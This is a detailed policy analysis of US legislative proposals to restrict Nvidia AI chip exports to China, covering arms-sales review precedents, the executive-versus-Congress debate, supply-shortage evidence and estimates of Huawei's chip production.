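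Congress originally had more power over arms sales than Mast's bill would give it over chip sales, although the bill's supporters often said Congress had reviewed arms sales in the same way since 1976. At first, the two houses could stop an arms sale with a concurrent resolution, which the president cannot veto. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress could not use such resolutions to overturn executive decisions. In 1986, Congress replaced them with joint resolutions, which the president can veto, so blocking a sale over his objection now requires a two-thirds vote in each house.

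No resolution of disapproval, concurrent or joint, has ever stopped an arms sale. Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* (2024) counts 298 of them between 1974 and December 2024, 171 concurrent and 127 joint. That total exaggerates how often Congress tried to block a sale. Senators introduced 61 of the resolutions on a single day, September 7, 1976, against sales ranging from missiles for Iran to aircraft training and maintenance for West Germany. Most never left committee.

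In 1981 the House voted 301 to 111 for a resolution against selling radar planes and other equipment to Saudi Arabia. President Ronald Reagan could not have vetoed the resolution, so opponents needed only a majority in the Senate, but they lost 48 to 52. Reagan had won over senators with written promises about the sale. Congress later barred delivery of the planes until he certified that he had kept those promises.

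Opponents came closest to defeating a veto in 1986, after Reagan proposed selling Saudi Arabia three kinds of missile. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2024) reports that the Senate voted 73 to 22 against the sale and the House 356 to 62, both well over two-thirds. Reagan vetoed the resolution, but on the same day he dropped the Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile that had caused much of the controversy, from the sale. The Senate then voted 66 to 34 to override, one vote short of two-thirds, and Saudi Arabia got the other two kinds of missile.

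The opponents lost the vote but still changed the sale. Reagan had also postponed a major sale to Jordan after Congress passed a joint resolution about it in 1985, the only one of the 127 such resolutions to become law. In 2016 a resolution against selling F-16 fighters to Pakistan failed, but members also objected to using American aid to pay for the planes. The State Department told Pakistan to use its own money, and the offer expired.

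Trump's first term is a less encouraging precedent for supporters of review. In May 2019 his administration declared an emergency to skip the waiting period on 22 arms transfers to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan. The Senate passed resolutions against all 22, and the House passed three of them. Trump vetoed those three, and the Senate failed to override him. He made no concession like Reagan's.

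### Whether notice and delay are enough

Khawam argues that the formal vote is a backstop and that most of the useful review happens before it. Since 1976 the executive branch has told the two foreign affairs committees about major arms sales in confidence before giving formal notice, and the committees now usually get 20 to 40 days to review each sale. Staff can ask for classified briefings and raise concerns, and a committee's chair or senior minority member can place a hold on the sale. The State Department generally waits to give formal notice until it has resolved the objection.

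Cooperating lets a president avoid a public fight that might embarrass the buyer, and it gives Congress less cause to pass stricter laws. If he withdraws a sale at this stage, it never appears among the resolutions, so the count of 298 misses some of Congress's successes, though nobody knows how many. The Congressional Research Service says only that opposition in Congress has affected the timing and content of some sales and "may have dissuaded" presidents from proposing others.

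Formal notice could matter for chips even without holds. When BIS licensed the H200, Moolenaar and Warren had to ask how many chips would go to China and who would buy them, and months later they had only part of the answer. Under the AI OVERWATCH Act, two committees would have this information before BIS issued the license. A joint resolution could put the buyer and the number of chips on the public record. A Chinese company planning a data center might also hesitate to rely on chips that faced a month of uncertainty in Washington.

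But a hold works only if the administration respects it. In February 2025 the second Trump administration ignored a hold and gave formal notice of $8 billion in arms sales to Israel. Later that month it used an emergency waiver for another sale to Israel, and in March 2026 it did so again for sales to Israel and the United Arab Emirates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026). The AI OVERWATCH Act has no emergency waiver, so BIS could not skip the notice for chips. The bill also has no informal stage, and Khawam doubts that one would develop under an administration that opposes the bill's purpose.

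Khawam would still prefer to extend review to Blackwell chips rather than ban them by law, because a ban can outlast the reasons for it. McGuire, who wants to bar all AI chip exports to China, worries more about what an administration would approve if it had the choice. The arms-sales record supports McGuire's approach if the aim is to stop a sale the president strongly wants. Khawam's approach is better suited to a president who can be persuaded to make smaller changes, as Reagan was.

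### How Congress took satellites away from Commerce

Congress has overruled a president on technology exports to China before. In 1996 Bill Clinton moved control of commercial satellite exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which was friendlier to exporters. American companies were launching satellites on Chinese rockets, and members of Congress came to suspect that the companies' engineers, while investigating failed launches, had helped China improve its missiles. In the defense bill for fiscal year 1999, Congress classified commercial satellites as defense articles and returned control of their export to the State Department.

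Clinton objected to the provision but signed the bill in October 1998. To block the provision, he would have had to veto the year's entire defense policy bill, so its supporters never needed two-thirds of each house to override a veto. The law then applied to every satellite export without another vote, and neither Clinton nor George W. Bush could return satellites to Commerce Department control on his own.

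The satellite law did not forbid exports. Moving the H200 from Commerce to State would do little to restrain Trump if he had already decided to sell it, because the State Department also answers to the president. The AI OVERWATCH Act would restrict him more on Blackwell chips, because BIS would have to refuse the license whatever he wanted.

Many in Congress also came to think the satellite law had lasted too long. American manufacturers complained for years that it sent customers to European competitors, even for satellites unrelated to China. Congress did not let the president loosen the controls until the defense bill for fiscal year 2013, more than 14 years after the original law, and it kept the ban on exports to China.

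## The case for leaving the decision to the president

Few members of Congress publicly defended the chip sales. David Sacks, a technology investor who served as the administration's AI czar (Ma, 2026), made the fullest case for them and against the bills. He thought the United States would have more leverage over Chinese AI if Chinese companies used American chips than if Huawei had the Chinese market to itself. He also wanted the president to decide which chips to sell. Sacks did not think this made him soft on Beijing. "I consider myself to be a China hawk," he said in Bloomberg's *Trump’s AI Czar David Sacks Rebuffs Criticism of China Stance* (2025).

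### Keeping China on American chips

Sacks never proposed selling China everything. In July 2025 he said the United States should keep its best chips from China and called the H20 "deprecated," as Lowe (2025), in *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*, reported. In December, eight days after Trump approved the H200, he explained his reasoning in a radio interview, Hugh Hewitt's *David Sacks, President Trump’s Czar On AI* (2025). It went roughly like this:

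1. A Chinese company that buys an older Nvidia chip doesn't buy one from Huawei, so Huawei has less money to expand production.
2. China's several hundred thousand AI developers keep writing programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. If they had to switch to Huawei's chips, they would start building up Huawei's software instead.
3. China is the world's second-largest chip market. If Huawei had it all, the company could grow large enough to export cheap chips around the world.

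Dependence also gives Washington leverage, because it can threaten to cut China off from a supplier it needs. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had talked of getting China "addicted" to American technology. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* raised the questions of how dependent China would let itself become and whether the United States could ever use that dependence. The program also mentioned an argument that China would be less likely to start a conflict over Taiwan if it depended on chips from Taiwanese factories.

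The leverage is limited because chips that China already has keep working after a cutoff, so Washington could withhold only new chips, support and software updates. Beijing also knew a cutoff was possible, because the Trump administration had blocked the H20 in April 2025. Wei Shaojun of China's semiconductor industry association said in January 2026 that importing Nvidia chips would not weaken China's resolve to develop its own, according to Khawam.

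"They're rejecting our chips," Sacks said in Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025), and he was unsure whether the approach would work. He told Hewitt that the Chinese government understood the strategy and was protecting Huawei from it. Hewitt thought a Chinese refusal completely answered the critics of the sales. A refusal does answer the fear that H200s will strengthen China, since few would arrive, but it also leaves Huawei with the market that Sacks wanted to take.

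Sacks used similar reasoning against the GAIN AI Act. In September 2025 he urged Republican senators to drop it and warned that the United States could lose the AI race to Huawei if American companies could not sell more widely, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). Mintz's *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions* describes the administration's concern that paperwork for foreign buyers would drive them to other suppliers, particularly in China. That concern was reasonable for the September text but applied much less to the October House bill, which dropped the worldwide license requirement.

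### Something to offer Beijing

A president who negotiates with China needs to be able to offer concessions and withdraw them. The Trump administration presented the return of H20 sales as a bargaining chip, according to the Rhodium Group, a research firm. The firm also saw the decision as an implicit admission that China's pressure, such as its control over licenses for critical raw materials, had worked.

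Chinese officials can hold up mineral shipments without asking a legislature. If Trump had to wait for Congress to change a law before offering a chip in return, he might not be able to settle the dispute in time. Under the AI OVERWATCH Act he could not offer a Blackwell chip at all, because the ban has no presidential waiver. Khawam defends the lack of a waiver by arguing that no plausible emergency would require sending advanced chips to China. But a president might want to offer the chips as a concession even without an emergency.

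Democrats objected to this use of the controls. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer said Trump was the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls," according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Elizabeth Warren wanted Congress to set the policy by law, with Nvidia's Jensen Huang "nowhere near the negotiating table." White House spokesman Kush Desai replied that the administration had "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history."

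That month, industry groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, asked congressional leaders to leave the Chip Security Act out of the defense bill. They argued that its location checks would reinforce a belief abroad that American products "cannot be trusted." That distrust would hurt sales to allies as well as to China, so even someone who wants no chips to go to China has a reason to oppose the bill.

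Beijing denounced the bills in July 2026, after senators moved to add three of them to the defense bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A negotiator might conclude that relief from such limits was worth something to China, though the protest shows little about how much Beijing wanted Nvidia's chips, because one of the three bills concerned chipmaking equipment. The H200 looked like a weak offer by then. Its sales in China had brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data center revenue in the second quarter, Roll Call reported.

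The bargaining argument is also hard to combine with Sacks's. If H200 sales weaken Huawei and make China dependent, Beijing has little reason to make concessions for them unless it expects the chips to help China more than the dependence hurts. An administration could reconcile the two arguments by selling older chips to create dependence and saving Blackwell for negotiations. A ban on Blackwell would then take away its best offer, though the ban could also protect a president from pressure, since Beijing gains nothing by demanding a chip he has no power to sell.

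### Limits that go out of date

The executive branch can change chip controls much faster than Congress can. It changed the controls on China four times between October 2022 and January 2026, while Congress took more than 14 years to loosen its satellite law.

If where to draw the line between leading and lagging chips "is always going to be up for debate," as Sacks told Hewitt, there is a case for giving the decision to someone who can revise it quickly. A limit fixed in law can become too strict. If a law banned the sale of chips with a TPP above 4,800 and Chinese companies then learned to make such chips in large numbers, American companies would lose the sales and China would have the computing power anyway. A fixed limit can also be too loose, as happened when Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under one.

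The sponsors of the AI OVERWATCH Act had partly allowed for this by letting BIS change the thresholds after a fixed period, 24 months in the January 2026 version. The version negotiators were considering in December would ban Blackwell sales for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). That is a long time in the chip business, but far shorter than the life of the satellite law.

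Khawam thinks Congress should have a role but shares some of the concern about rigidity. He argues that a ban that comes up for revision just as an administration leaves office "telegraphs distrust and invites resistance." Brian Mast, the bill's author, said he was supporting Trump's policy, since Trump had already declined to sell Blackwell chips to China. On those chips, Mast and the White House disagreed mainly about whether Trump should be free to change his mind.

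### Issa's objection

At the January committee meeting on the bill, Darrell Issa said that "Congress is not a good regulator," Roll Call reported. He wanted Mast to revise the bill with the administration and suggested moving Congress's review to the start of the licensing process.

Having Congress review an application at the same time as BIS and the other departments could save a good deal of time. The departments can take up to 39 days even if nobody objects. Mast's bill would add a 30-day wait after that, for a total of up to 69 days, or 99 if the summer recess extended the wait to 60. If the reviews ran together, the 30-day wait might add nothing to the total.

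But the two committees would know less at that point. BIS would not yet have settled the license conditions, and the bill requires it to certify that those conditions will keep the chips from helping China's military. Committee staff would also spend time on applications that BIS would refuse anyway. One solution would be an early notice followed by a much shorter one when the conditions were final. Arms sales already work somewhat like this, with informal consultation before the formal notice.

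Huang objected to involving a second body. "One source in the government to enforce laws I think is plenty," he said in January, according to Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*. But BIS would still issue the licenses and enforce their conditions under the AI OVERWATCH Act.

Issa's complaint was about procedure. The two Republicans who voted against the bill, Andy Barr and Rich McCormick, gave no reasons at the meeting. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott did not signal support for the chip bills until December 3, 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

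### The posts of January 2026

Much of the public opposition to the AI OVERWATCH Act came from social media. On January 15, the day after Trump formally approved H200 sales, conservative accounts on X began attacking the bill, which had received little attention since December. The newsletter Model Republic collected posts from about a dozen accounts, at least four of which had more than a million followers. All the posts appeared within about 27 hours.

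The posts were very similar. Seven contained some version of the claim that the bill would "strip" Trump of power, and four mentioned his authority as commander in chief. Three included warnings about Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader. Two contained the phrase "Democrats and their Deep State partners." Two also had the same typing error, a lowercase L in place of the capital I in "AI," which suggests copying from a shared text.

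Some of the claims were false. Several accounts described the bill as a Democratic project, but Mast and all its cosponsors were Republicans. The activist Laura Loomer wrote that Jeffries could "greenlight" chip sales to China, but the bill only gave Congress a way to block them. Sacks shared a post that accused "Never Trumpers" and former Obama and Biden staffers of orchestrating the bill, and commented "Correct." Model Republic acknowledged that he may have been endorsing only the post's argument about presidential authority.

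Model Republic suspected that the posts were organized by Influenceable, a public relations firm that had reportedly paid influencers $1,000 or more per post in an earlier campaign. Six of the accounts had documented or apparent ties to the firm's past work. The evidence was circumstantial, and the newsletter said it did not know whether Influenceable or anyone else had organized the posts. Nvidia, Influenceable and the accounts it could reach did not respond to its questions. In *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign*, published a month later, the newsletter's writer, Johnston, was more confident that the evidence pointed to a paid operation, "likely Influenceable."

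In a post aimed at Huang, which the Daily Caller News Foundation quoted, Mast accused Nvidia and its "paid minions" of trying to get millions of AI chips to Chinese military companies. He also offered to debate Huang. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, told the committee that people were "literally being paid to go and hold these opinions." Nvidia had an interest in defeating the bill, but it has not confirmed any connection to the posts, and Model Republic did not identify who paid for them, if anyone did. The committee still approved the bill within a week.

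### Whether the bills intrude on presidential power

The posts repeated a constitutional objection that people close to the White House were also making. An ally of the White House asked Axios (2026) whether Mast really wanted to take foreign policy from Trump and give it to "whichever party is in control of Congress." On this view, the president conducts foreign policy, which includes chip sales to China, so a law that restricts those sales interferes with his job.

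The text of the Constitution gives this objection little support. Article II makes the president commander in chief, lets him make treaties with the Senate's consent and has him receive ambassadors, but it does not mention exports. Article I gives Congress power over foreign commerce, which includes exports. A company's sale of chips to a Chinese customer is commerce even when it has military consequences.

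Defenders of broad presidential power often cite a 1936 Supreme Court decision that called the president the "sole organ" of the federal government in international relations. In that case, President Franklin Roosevelt had acted under a resolution of Congress to ban arms sales to two South American countries at war, so the decision is a poor precedent for a president who wants to allow a sale that Congress has forbidden.

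Later practice also favors Congress. Khawam counts four comprehensive laws on dual-use exports since 1949, in which Congress set the goals and limits of the president's authority. Even the emergency powers that presidents used when the export law lapsed came from Congress. Mast modeled his bill on the current procedure for reviewing arms sales, which no court has struck down.

Outright bans have precedents too. The Arms Export Control Act forbids munitions sales to governments that sponsor terrorism, although the president can waive that ban if he notifies Congress and finds the sale essential to national security. A 1998 law overruled President Clinton's decision about which department should control satellite exports. A chip ban without a waiver would restrict the president more than the munitions ban does. That may be a good reason to add a waiver, but it does not make the ban unconstitutional.

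The White House does formally raise the commander-in-chief argument when it thinks a bill interferes with the military. In July 2026, the Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026) used it against a section of the House defense bill that would delay changes to the military's regional commands. The statement did not mention chip exports, but it addressed the committee's text, and the chip bills were only proposed amendments to that text.

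A law that let a single committee stop a chip sale would be more vulnerable in court. Khawam warns that giving legal force to committee holds could raise constitutional concerns, and the Supreme Court's 1983 ruling on concurrent resolutions supports this warning. The AI OVERWATCH Act avoids this problem by using a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

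## Would a priority rule have got American buyers more chips?

Sponsors of the GAIN AI Act assumed that Americans were short of chips and that chips for China used the same scarce inputs as chips for American buyers. An Nvidia spokesperson called the shortage "a problem that does not exist," Transformer reported.

Even if the sponsors were right on both points, a priority rule would have helped American buyers only if it shortened their wait. They were waiting for Blackwell chips, but not for older ones. The H20s on sale in 2025 probably didn't reduce their supply, but the H200s that Nvidia built in 2026 probably did. It is far harder to say how much sooner anyone would have got a chip.

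### Who was waiting, and for what

In October 2024, customers had already booked Nvidia's Blackwell chips about 12 months ahead, according to a trade report that Americans for Responsible Innovation cited. When Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made his "sold out" remark to investors in August 2025, he also described startups scrambling for capacity to train their models.

Nvidia denied any shortage on September 2, 2025, the day Banks and Warren proposed their amendment, as Wccftech's *NVIDIA Debunks Reports of H100/H200 AI GPUs Being Sold Out* (2025) reported. Nvidia said in a statement reproduced by TipRanks that cloud companies could rent out every H100 and H200 they had running, but that it had "more than enough" of both to fill new orders without delay.

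A cloud company may have customers lining up for its H200s and still not buy more, because it lacks the electricity to run them or would rather wait for Blackwells. The sales figures also support Nvidia. The most thorough public test of the bill's premise is the Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (March 2026). It puts combined sales of H100s and H200s at 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024, 127,000 a year later and 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s by then. Over the same year the price of renting an H200 rose from about $3.20 an hour to $4.00.

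But Nvidia had not said that customers could get Blackwells without delay. IFP puts Nvidia's reported backlog in late 2025 at 3.6 million Blackwells. The policy analyst Paul Triolo argued that waits of several months might be normal for such complicated products, and a long order book doesn't prove a shortage. Huang's forecast in March 2026 is stronger evidence of one. He expected at least $1 trillion in sales of Blackwell and its successor, Rubin, through 2027, and added, "we are going to be short." In November 2026 Nvidia forecast $130 billion in revenue for the next quarter without counting on any from China (Wraight, 2026, *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn*).

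Some buyers were short of electricity rather than chips, and a priority rule doesn't help a company that can't power more chips. Brookings quotes Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, saying in October 2025 that the company had lacked "the space or the power" in recent years, not processors. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said a day later that power might be the bottleneck and that the bottleneck could shift to chips at some point.

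### Whether an H20 takes the place of a Blackwell

Hopper and Blackwell chips both need processors cut from silicon wafers, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the processors for Nvidia's chips, and nearly all leading American AI chips rely on its packaging technology, CoWoS. IFP compared what the H200 and the B200, a Blackwell chip, take from each supply:

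| Input | H200 | B200 | Can Nvidia switch it between them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | TSMC's 4N process | TSMC's 4NP process | Not directly, but the processes use nearly all the same tools |
| Memory | Six stacks of eight-layer HBM3e | Eight stacks of the same memory | Yes, at once |
| Packaging | CoWoS-S | CoWoS-L | Not directly, though some equipment is the same |

The H20 is a Hopper chip like the H200, so TSMC presumably makes the two in much the same way. Nvidia was right that an H20 and a Blackwell are different products, and TSMC can't turn a half-finished H20 into a Blackwell. But it can convert a production line over time. A short run of Hopper chips might therefore not delay any Blackwells, while a long run probably would delay some if TSMC had no spare capacity. TSMC had very little, and said in late 2025 that its CoWoS capacity was sold out into 2026.

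Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund thought the distinction between the chips made little sense and argued that Nvidia could build Blackwells for Americans instead of H20s. His argument holds for chips Nvidia has yet to build, but when the administration reversed the April ban, Nvidia was selling H20s from stock. It had stopped making them and given up the capacity it had reserved at TSMC, Tom's Hardware reported. By late August it had not shipped any under the new licenses, according to a company filing quoted by Capital Brief.

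Reports conflicted on whether Nvidia would make more H20s. Tom's Hardware said it would not, while EM360Tech described a new order at TSMC and a lead time of up to nine months. TrendForce's *NVIDIA H20 & RTX PRO Drive China's AI Chip Market* estimated that resumed sales would raise the H20's share of all HBM use to 6% for 2025. By stopping H20s, a priority rule could therefore have freed at most roughly 6% of the HBM used that year, and probably less, because some of those chips already existed. Beijing's objections to the H20, which S&P Global (2025) was still reporting in November, reduced that amount further.

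### Moolenaar turns to memory

The H200 approval strengthened the case for the bill because Chinese orders exceeded Nvidia's stock. John Moolenaar had compared the H20 with Huawei's processors in his July 2025 letter. In a letter of January 14, 2026, he was more concerned with the memory attached to the processor (House Select Committee on China, 2026).

BIS had just released its H200 rule, which required exporters to certify that their sales would not delay American orders. Moolenaar praised the requirement but questioned whether anyone could meet it. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, which dominate the memory market, expected shortages through 2026. The H200 uses HBM3e memory, as do Nvidia's best Blackwell chips. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, and Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock, so it would have to build the rest by "cannibalizing memory" that American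 customers could have used. Moolenaar asked for a briefing by January 25 on the supply of HBM3e and how it would affect licenses.

His reasoning holds for newly built chips, but his numbers overstate the problem. Filling all two million orders would have meant building 1.3 million H200s, which would have used enough memory for 975,000 B200s. But the rule also capped exports, at no more than about a million chips by IFP's estimate. Existing stock would have covered most of those, leaving at most 300,000 to build, and Nvidia had built about 250,000 of them by early March.

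The memory shortage has since grown worse. In July 2026, SK Hynix's chief executive predicted that 2027 would be the worst year yet (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). Industry sources said that by August, memory makers had finished much of their negotiation over who would get their 2027 output (Han, 2026, *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply*). In late October, SK Hynix said the shortage could last through 2030 and that long-term agreements already covered more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*).

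The signed contracts are better evidence than the forecast for 2030. A memory maker has an interest in warning customers about shortages, and investors seem less sure of them. SK Hynix's shares had lost about half their value since mid-year, partly because investors feared that AI spending would slow.

### How many more chips Americans might have had

IFP estimated what Americans lose when Nvidia builds an H200 for China. An H200 takes six stacks of memory and a B200 takes eight, so the memory in one H200 is enough for three-quarters of a B200. Measured in trillions of 8-bit operations per second:

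0.75 × 4,500 = 3,375 lost by American buyers, against 1,979 gained by China

By this estimate, the United States gives up about 1.7 times as much computing power as China receives. IFP presents this as a maximum because the estimate assumes that memory makers cannot produce more HBM3e. The figure also depends on memory being the bottleneck. A B200 has two processor dies and an H200 has one, so if wafers were the scarcest input, making one fewer H200 would free enough of them for only about half a B200. The American loss would then be about 1.1 times China's gain.

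The 250,000 H200s that Nvidia built in early 2026 used enough memory for about 187,500 B200s, or 5% of the 3.6 million Blackwells on order. A priority rule that stopped production of those H200s would have helped some buyers, but it could have filled at most that 5% of the backlog.

In early March 2026, with no priority rule in force, Nvidia stopped making H200s for China because Beijing had not yet let them in, and it reportedly moved the capacity to Rubin chips to meet American demand. It restarted H200 production later that month after getting China's approval. The pause is the best public evidence that stopping sales to China can free capacity for Americans, although nobody has shown which customers got their Rubins earlier.

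Priority would have changed less for chips already in a warehouse, since Americans could have bought them anyway. But the bill barred sellers from giving foreign buyers better terms, which might have saved a small American company several thousand dollars a chip. China was reportedly paying about $27,000 for an H200, while online prices in the United States ran from about $30,000 to $34,000. Large buyers had less to gain, as some customers could reportedly get H200s for $17,000 to $19,000.

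Startups would not necessarily have received the extra Blackwells either, because the bill put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones without giving startups priority over larger American buyers such as Microsoft.

### What the critics got right

The trade lawyer Thomas Howell's critique for CSIS addressed the version the Senate passed in October 2025, which still had the September terms. Brookings published its critique on December 3, after the sponsors had rewritten the bill. Several of the criticisms no longer applied to the new texts.

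| Criticism | September text | Later bills |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese buyers could lose a deal at the last minute | Applies | Applies |
| Rivals could see Nvidia's prices | Applies | Senate bill protects pricing data |
| Sellers would need licenses for most of the world | Applies | No longer applies |
| Chips for game consoles would be covered | Applies | No longer applies |
| Normal production time could count as a backlog | Applies | Mostly fixed, but "standard" lead times are open to dispute |
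| Lost sales would help Chinese chipmakers | Applies | Applies |

Brookings argued that the right of first refusal would weaken Nvidia's bargaining position on price. A Chinese company would negotiate knowing that an American buyer could take the chips once the terms were settled, so it might offer less or make no offer. Foreign chipmakers could also use the public notices to undercut Nvidia. The Senate's November bill had already removed much of the second risk, though sellers still had to announce that chips were available. Chinese buyers still faced uncertainty, but that matters less to a seller with plenty of other customers.

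Howell's comparison with the diffusion rule also fits the September text best. The Biden administration issued that rule in January 2025, and Trump withdrew it before it took effect. It would have limited chip exports to most of the world. CSIS describes it as partly meant to keep at least half of American companies' AI chip production at home, and Howell saw the same idea in the right of first refusal. The later bills dropped the worldwide licensing and applied a 50% requirement only to cloud companies that wanted an exemption.

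He also warned that licensing paperwork could delay chips for American and foreign customers alike. In a September 8 letter to congressional leaders, the Information Technology Industry Council added that the bill would strain BIS's limited staff and budget (ITI, 2025). Narrowing the license requirement reduced this problem, but sales to China would still have faced the 15-business-day notice and then a license review.

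Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supported the bill, responded to the claim that there was no shortage by arguing that if Nvidia had chips to spare, it could fill every American order and then sell to China, so the bill should hardly affect it. This is mostly right, although the notices and the risk of a disputed certification would have burdened Nvidia somewhat even when chips were plentiful. Brookings pointed out that regulators could later blame a company for failing to foresee a shortage that a supplier had caused.

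Howell called the bill a solution to "a problem that does not exist." In September 2026 he wrote about memory shortages across several industries in *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026). The two positions are compatible, since phone makers can run short of memory while AI companies get all they need, but his earlier confidence looks premature.

His complaint that the bill was protectionism rather than security policy still applied after every revision. The sponsors promoted the bill as an America First measure, so they would not have objected much to that description.

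### Why Microsoft and Nvidia took opposite sides

Microsoft supported the bill publicly, and Amazon privately told Senate staff that it did too, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Asianet Newsable summarized. Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips* reported that Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it.

Microsoft is a large buyer, so it benefits when Nvidia has fewer other customers. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* argued that Chinese buyers would compete directly with existing ones, and that the extra demand might let Nvidia raise its prices enough to cover the government's 25% share. Nvidia and the association's other members sell chips, so they wanted more buyers and fewer conditions on each sale.

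A chip shortage alone probably doesn't explain Microsoft's position. Two weeks before the *Journal* story, Hood said Microsoft's problem was space and power. The bill's exemption for trusted cloud companies was useful to Microsoft whether or not it was waiting for chips.

### The records that would settle it

Most of the missing evidence is in company files. IFP drew up questions for BIS to ask when it reviews an H200 license, and they suggest what a proper test would need:

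- every unfilled American order, with the chip, price and promised delivery date;
- the price and terms offered to the Chinese buyer;
- how Nvidia divides its wafers, memory and packaging among its products;
- what TSMC and the memory makers would do with any capacity that a canceled Chinese order freed.

Nvidia can't answer the question about TSMC's other customers, so BIS would have to ask the suppliers. It would also need to know whether the American buyers on the waiting list had data centers with power ready for the chips.

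BIS could first use those records to examine March 2026, when Nvidia moved capacity from the H200 to Rubin. It could compare the delivery dates Nvidia had promised American customers before the move with the dates their chips arrived.

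## Would refusing the sales hold China back or build up Huawei?

If Huawei could soon supply China with plenty of good AI chips, refusing to sell Nvidia's would cost American companies money and do little to limit Chinese labs. If it couldn't, every refused sale would leave those labs with less computing power. The White House leaned toward the first view when Trump approved H200 sales in December 2025, while John Moolenaar held the second.

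### The reported basis for the H200 approval

The fullest public account of the decision comes from one unnamed person familiar with the deliberations, cited in Bloomberg's *Trump's Reprieve for Nvidia's H200 Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025). Officials had considered everything from selling China no AI chips to flooding its market in order to overwhelm Huawei. They chose to sell the H200 and keep newer chips for American customers, which the person said would leave those customers about 18 months ahead.

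The officials had concluded that the sales carried less risk because Huawei already had comparable products. They looked mainly at CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips into one system. They found that it performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, which links 72 Blackwell chips. They also thought Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. In June 2025 the US government had estimated that Huawei could make only 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports* compared the officials' new figure with earlier reports that Huawei planned to make 600,000.

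The estimate of Huawei's chip production mattered more than the speed of its CloudMatrix system. Huawei could build about 520 of the systems with 200,000 chips and about 7,800 with three million.

### Moolenaar's reply

Moolenaar answered the Bloomberg report in a December 12 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which the House Select Committee on China published. He accepted that CloudMatrix beat the NVL72 on a single-system benchmark, but pointed out that it needed more than five times as many chips. He thought AI development depended on a country's total computing power, and he cited an estimate that the United States had about 75% of the world's.

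He also denied that the 910C showed what Chinese factories could do. The research firm TechInsights had examined the chip and found critical components from TSMC in Taiwan and from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. TSMC had made nearly three million chips for a shell company that was buying them for Huawei. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, names Sophgo as the likely shell company. Moolenaar expected the Commerce Department's action against TSMC to end this trade. He thought it "far from clear" that China could then make the 910C in large numbers, "or even at all."

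His evidence was weakest on Huawei's next chip. Citing an article on the investment website AInvest, he wrote that Huawei had announced a "910D" in July and that it was a step backward from the 910C. Huawei's official roadmap, published in September, had no 910D. Caixin Global's *Huawei unveils three year AI chip roadmap* (2025) lists two versions of an Ascend 950 for 2026, the 960 for late 2027 and the 970 for a year later. CNAS did expect a 910D, but assumed it would roughly match Nvidia's H100, which would make it better than the 910C.

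Moolenaar was still right that Huawei's next chip would be weaker. McGuire compared the published specifications and found that both versions of the Ascend 950 have a lower TPP than the 910C. He thought this could mean that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, was struggling to make powerful chips, and that TSMC had made most or all of the earlier ones.

Moolenaar asked for a briefing by January 15 on the evidence behind the H200 decision. BIS issued the rule allowing the sales on January 13.

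### How good Huawei's chips are, and how many it makes

Analysts at Bernstein put the 910C's TPP at 12,800, the South China Morning Post reported. That is 81% of the H200's. But according to McGuire, DeepSeek's researchers found that in use the 910C performed only 60% as well as an H100, which has the same TPP as the H200 but slower memory.

The argument that China could replace chips Washington withheld was much stronger for the H20 than for the H200, except on memory. Axios' *What to know about Nvidia's Chinese competitors* (2025) cites Bernstein research that put the processing performance of Huawei's older 910B at more than twice the H20's.

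Estimates of how many chips Huawei made in 2025 differ by a factor of four. McGuire's analysis cites people familiar with Huawei's plans, who expected 300,000 to 400,000. It also cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which thought Huawei could have as many as 1.5 million processor dies but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked enough high-bandwidth memory. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* later reported that the market research firm IDC had counted about 812,000 Huawei chips shipped in China that year. McGuire had used almost the same number, 800,000, for a deliberately aggressive scenario.

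IDC put 2025 shipments by all Chinese vendors at 1.65 million chips, but it probably counted many weaker ones. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts that those vendors will ship 2.12 million high-end chips in 2026, up 136%, which implies only about 900,000 in 2025.

IDC's count also does not show that Chinese factories made the chips. Each 910C combines two dies, so the nearly three million dies that TSMC supplied would have been enough for almost 1.5 million 910Cs. If Huawei had enough memory, it could have shipped everything IDC counted in 2025 from that stock.

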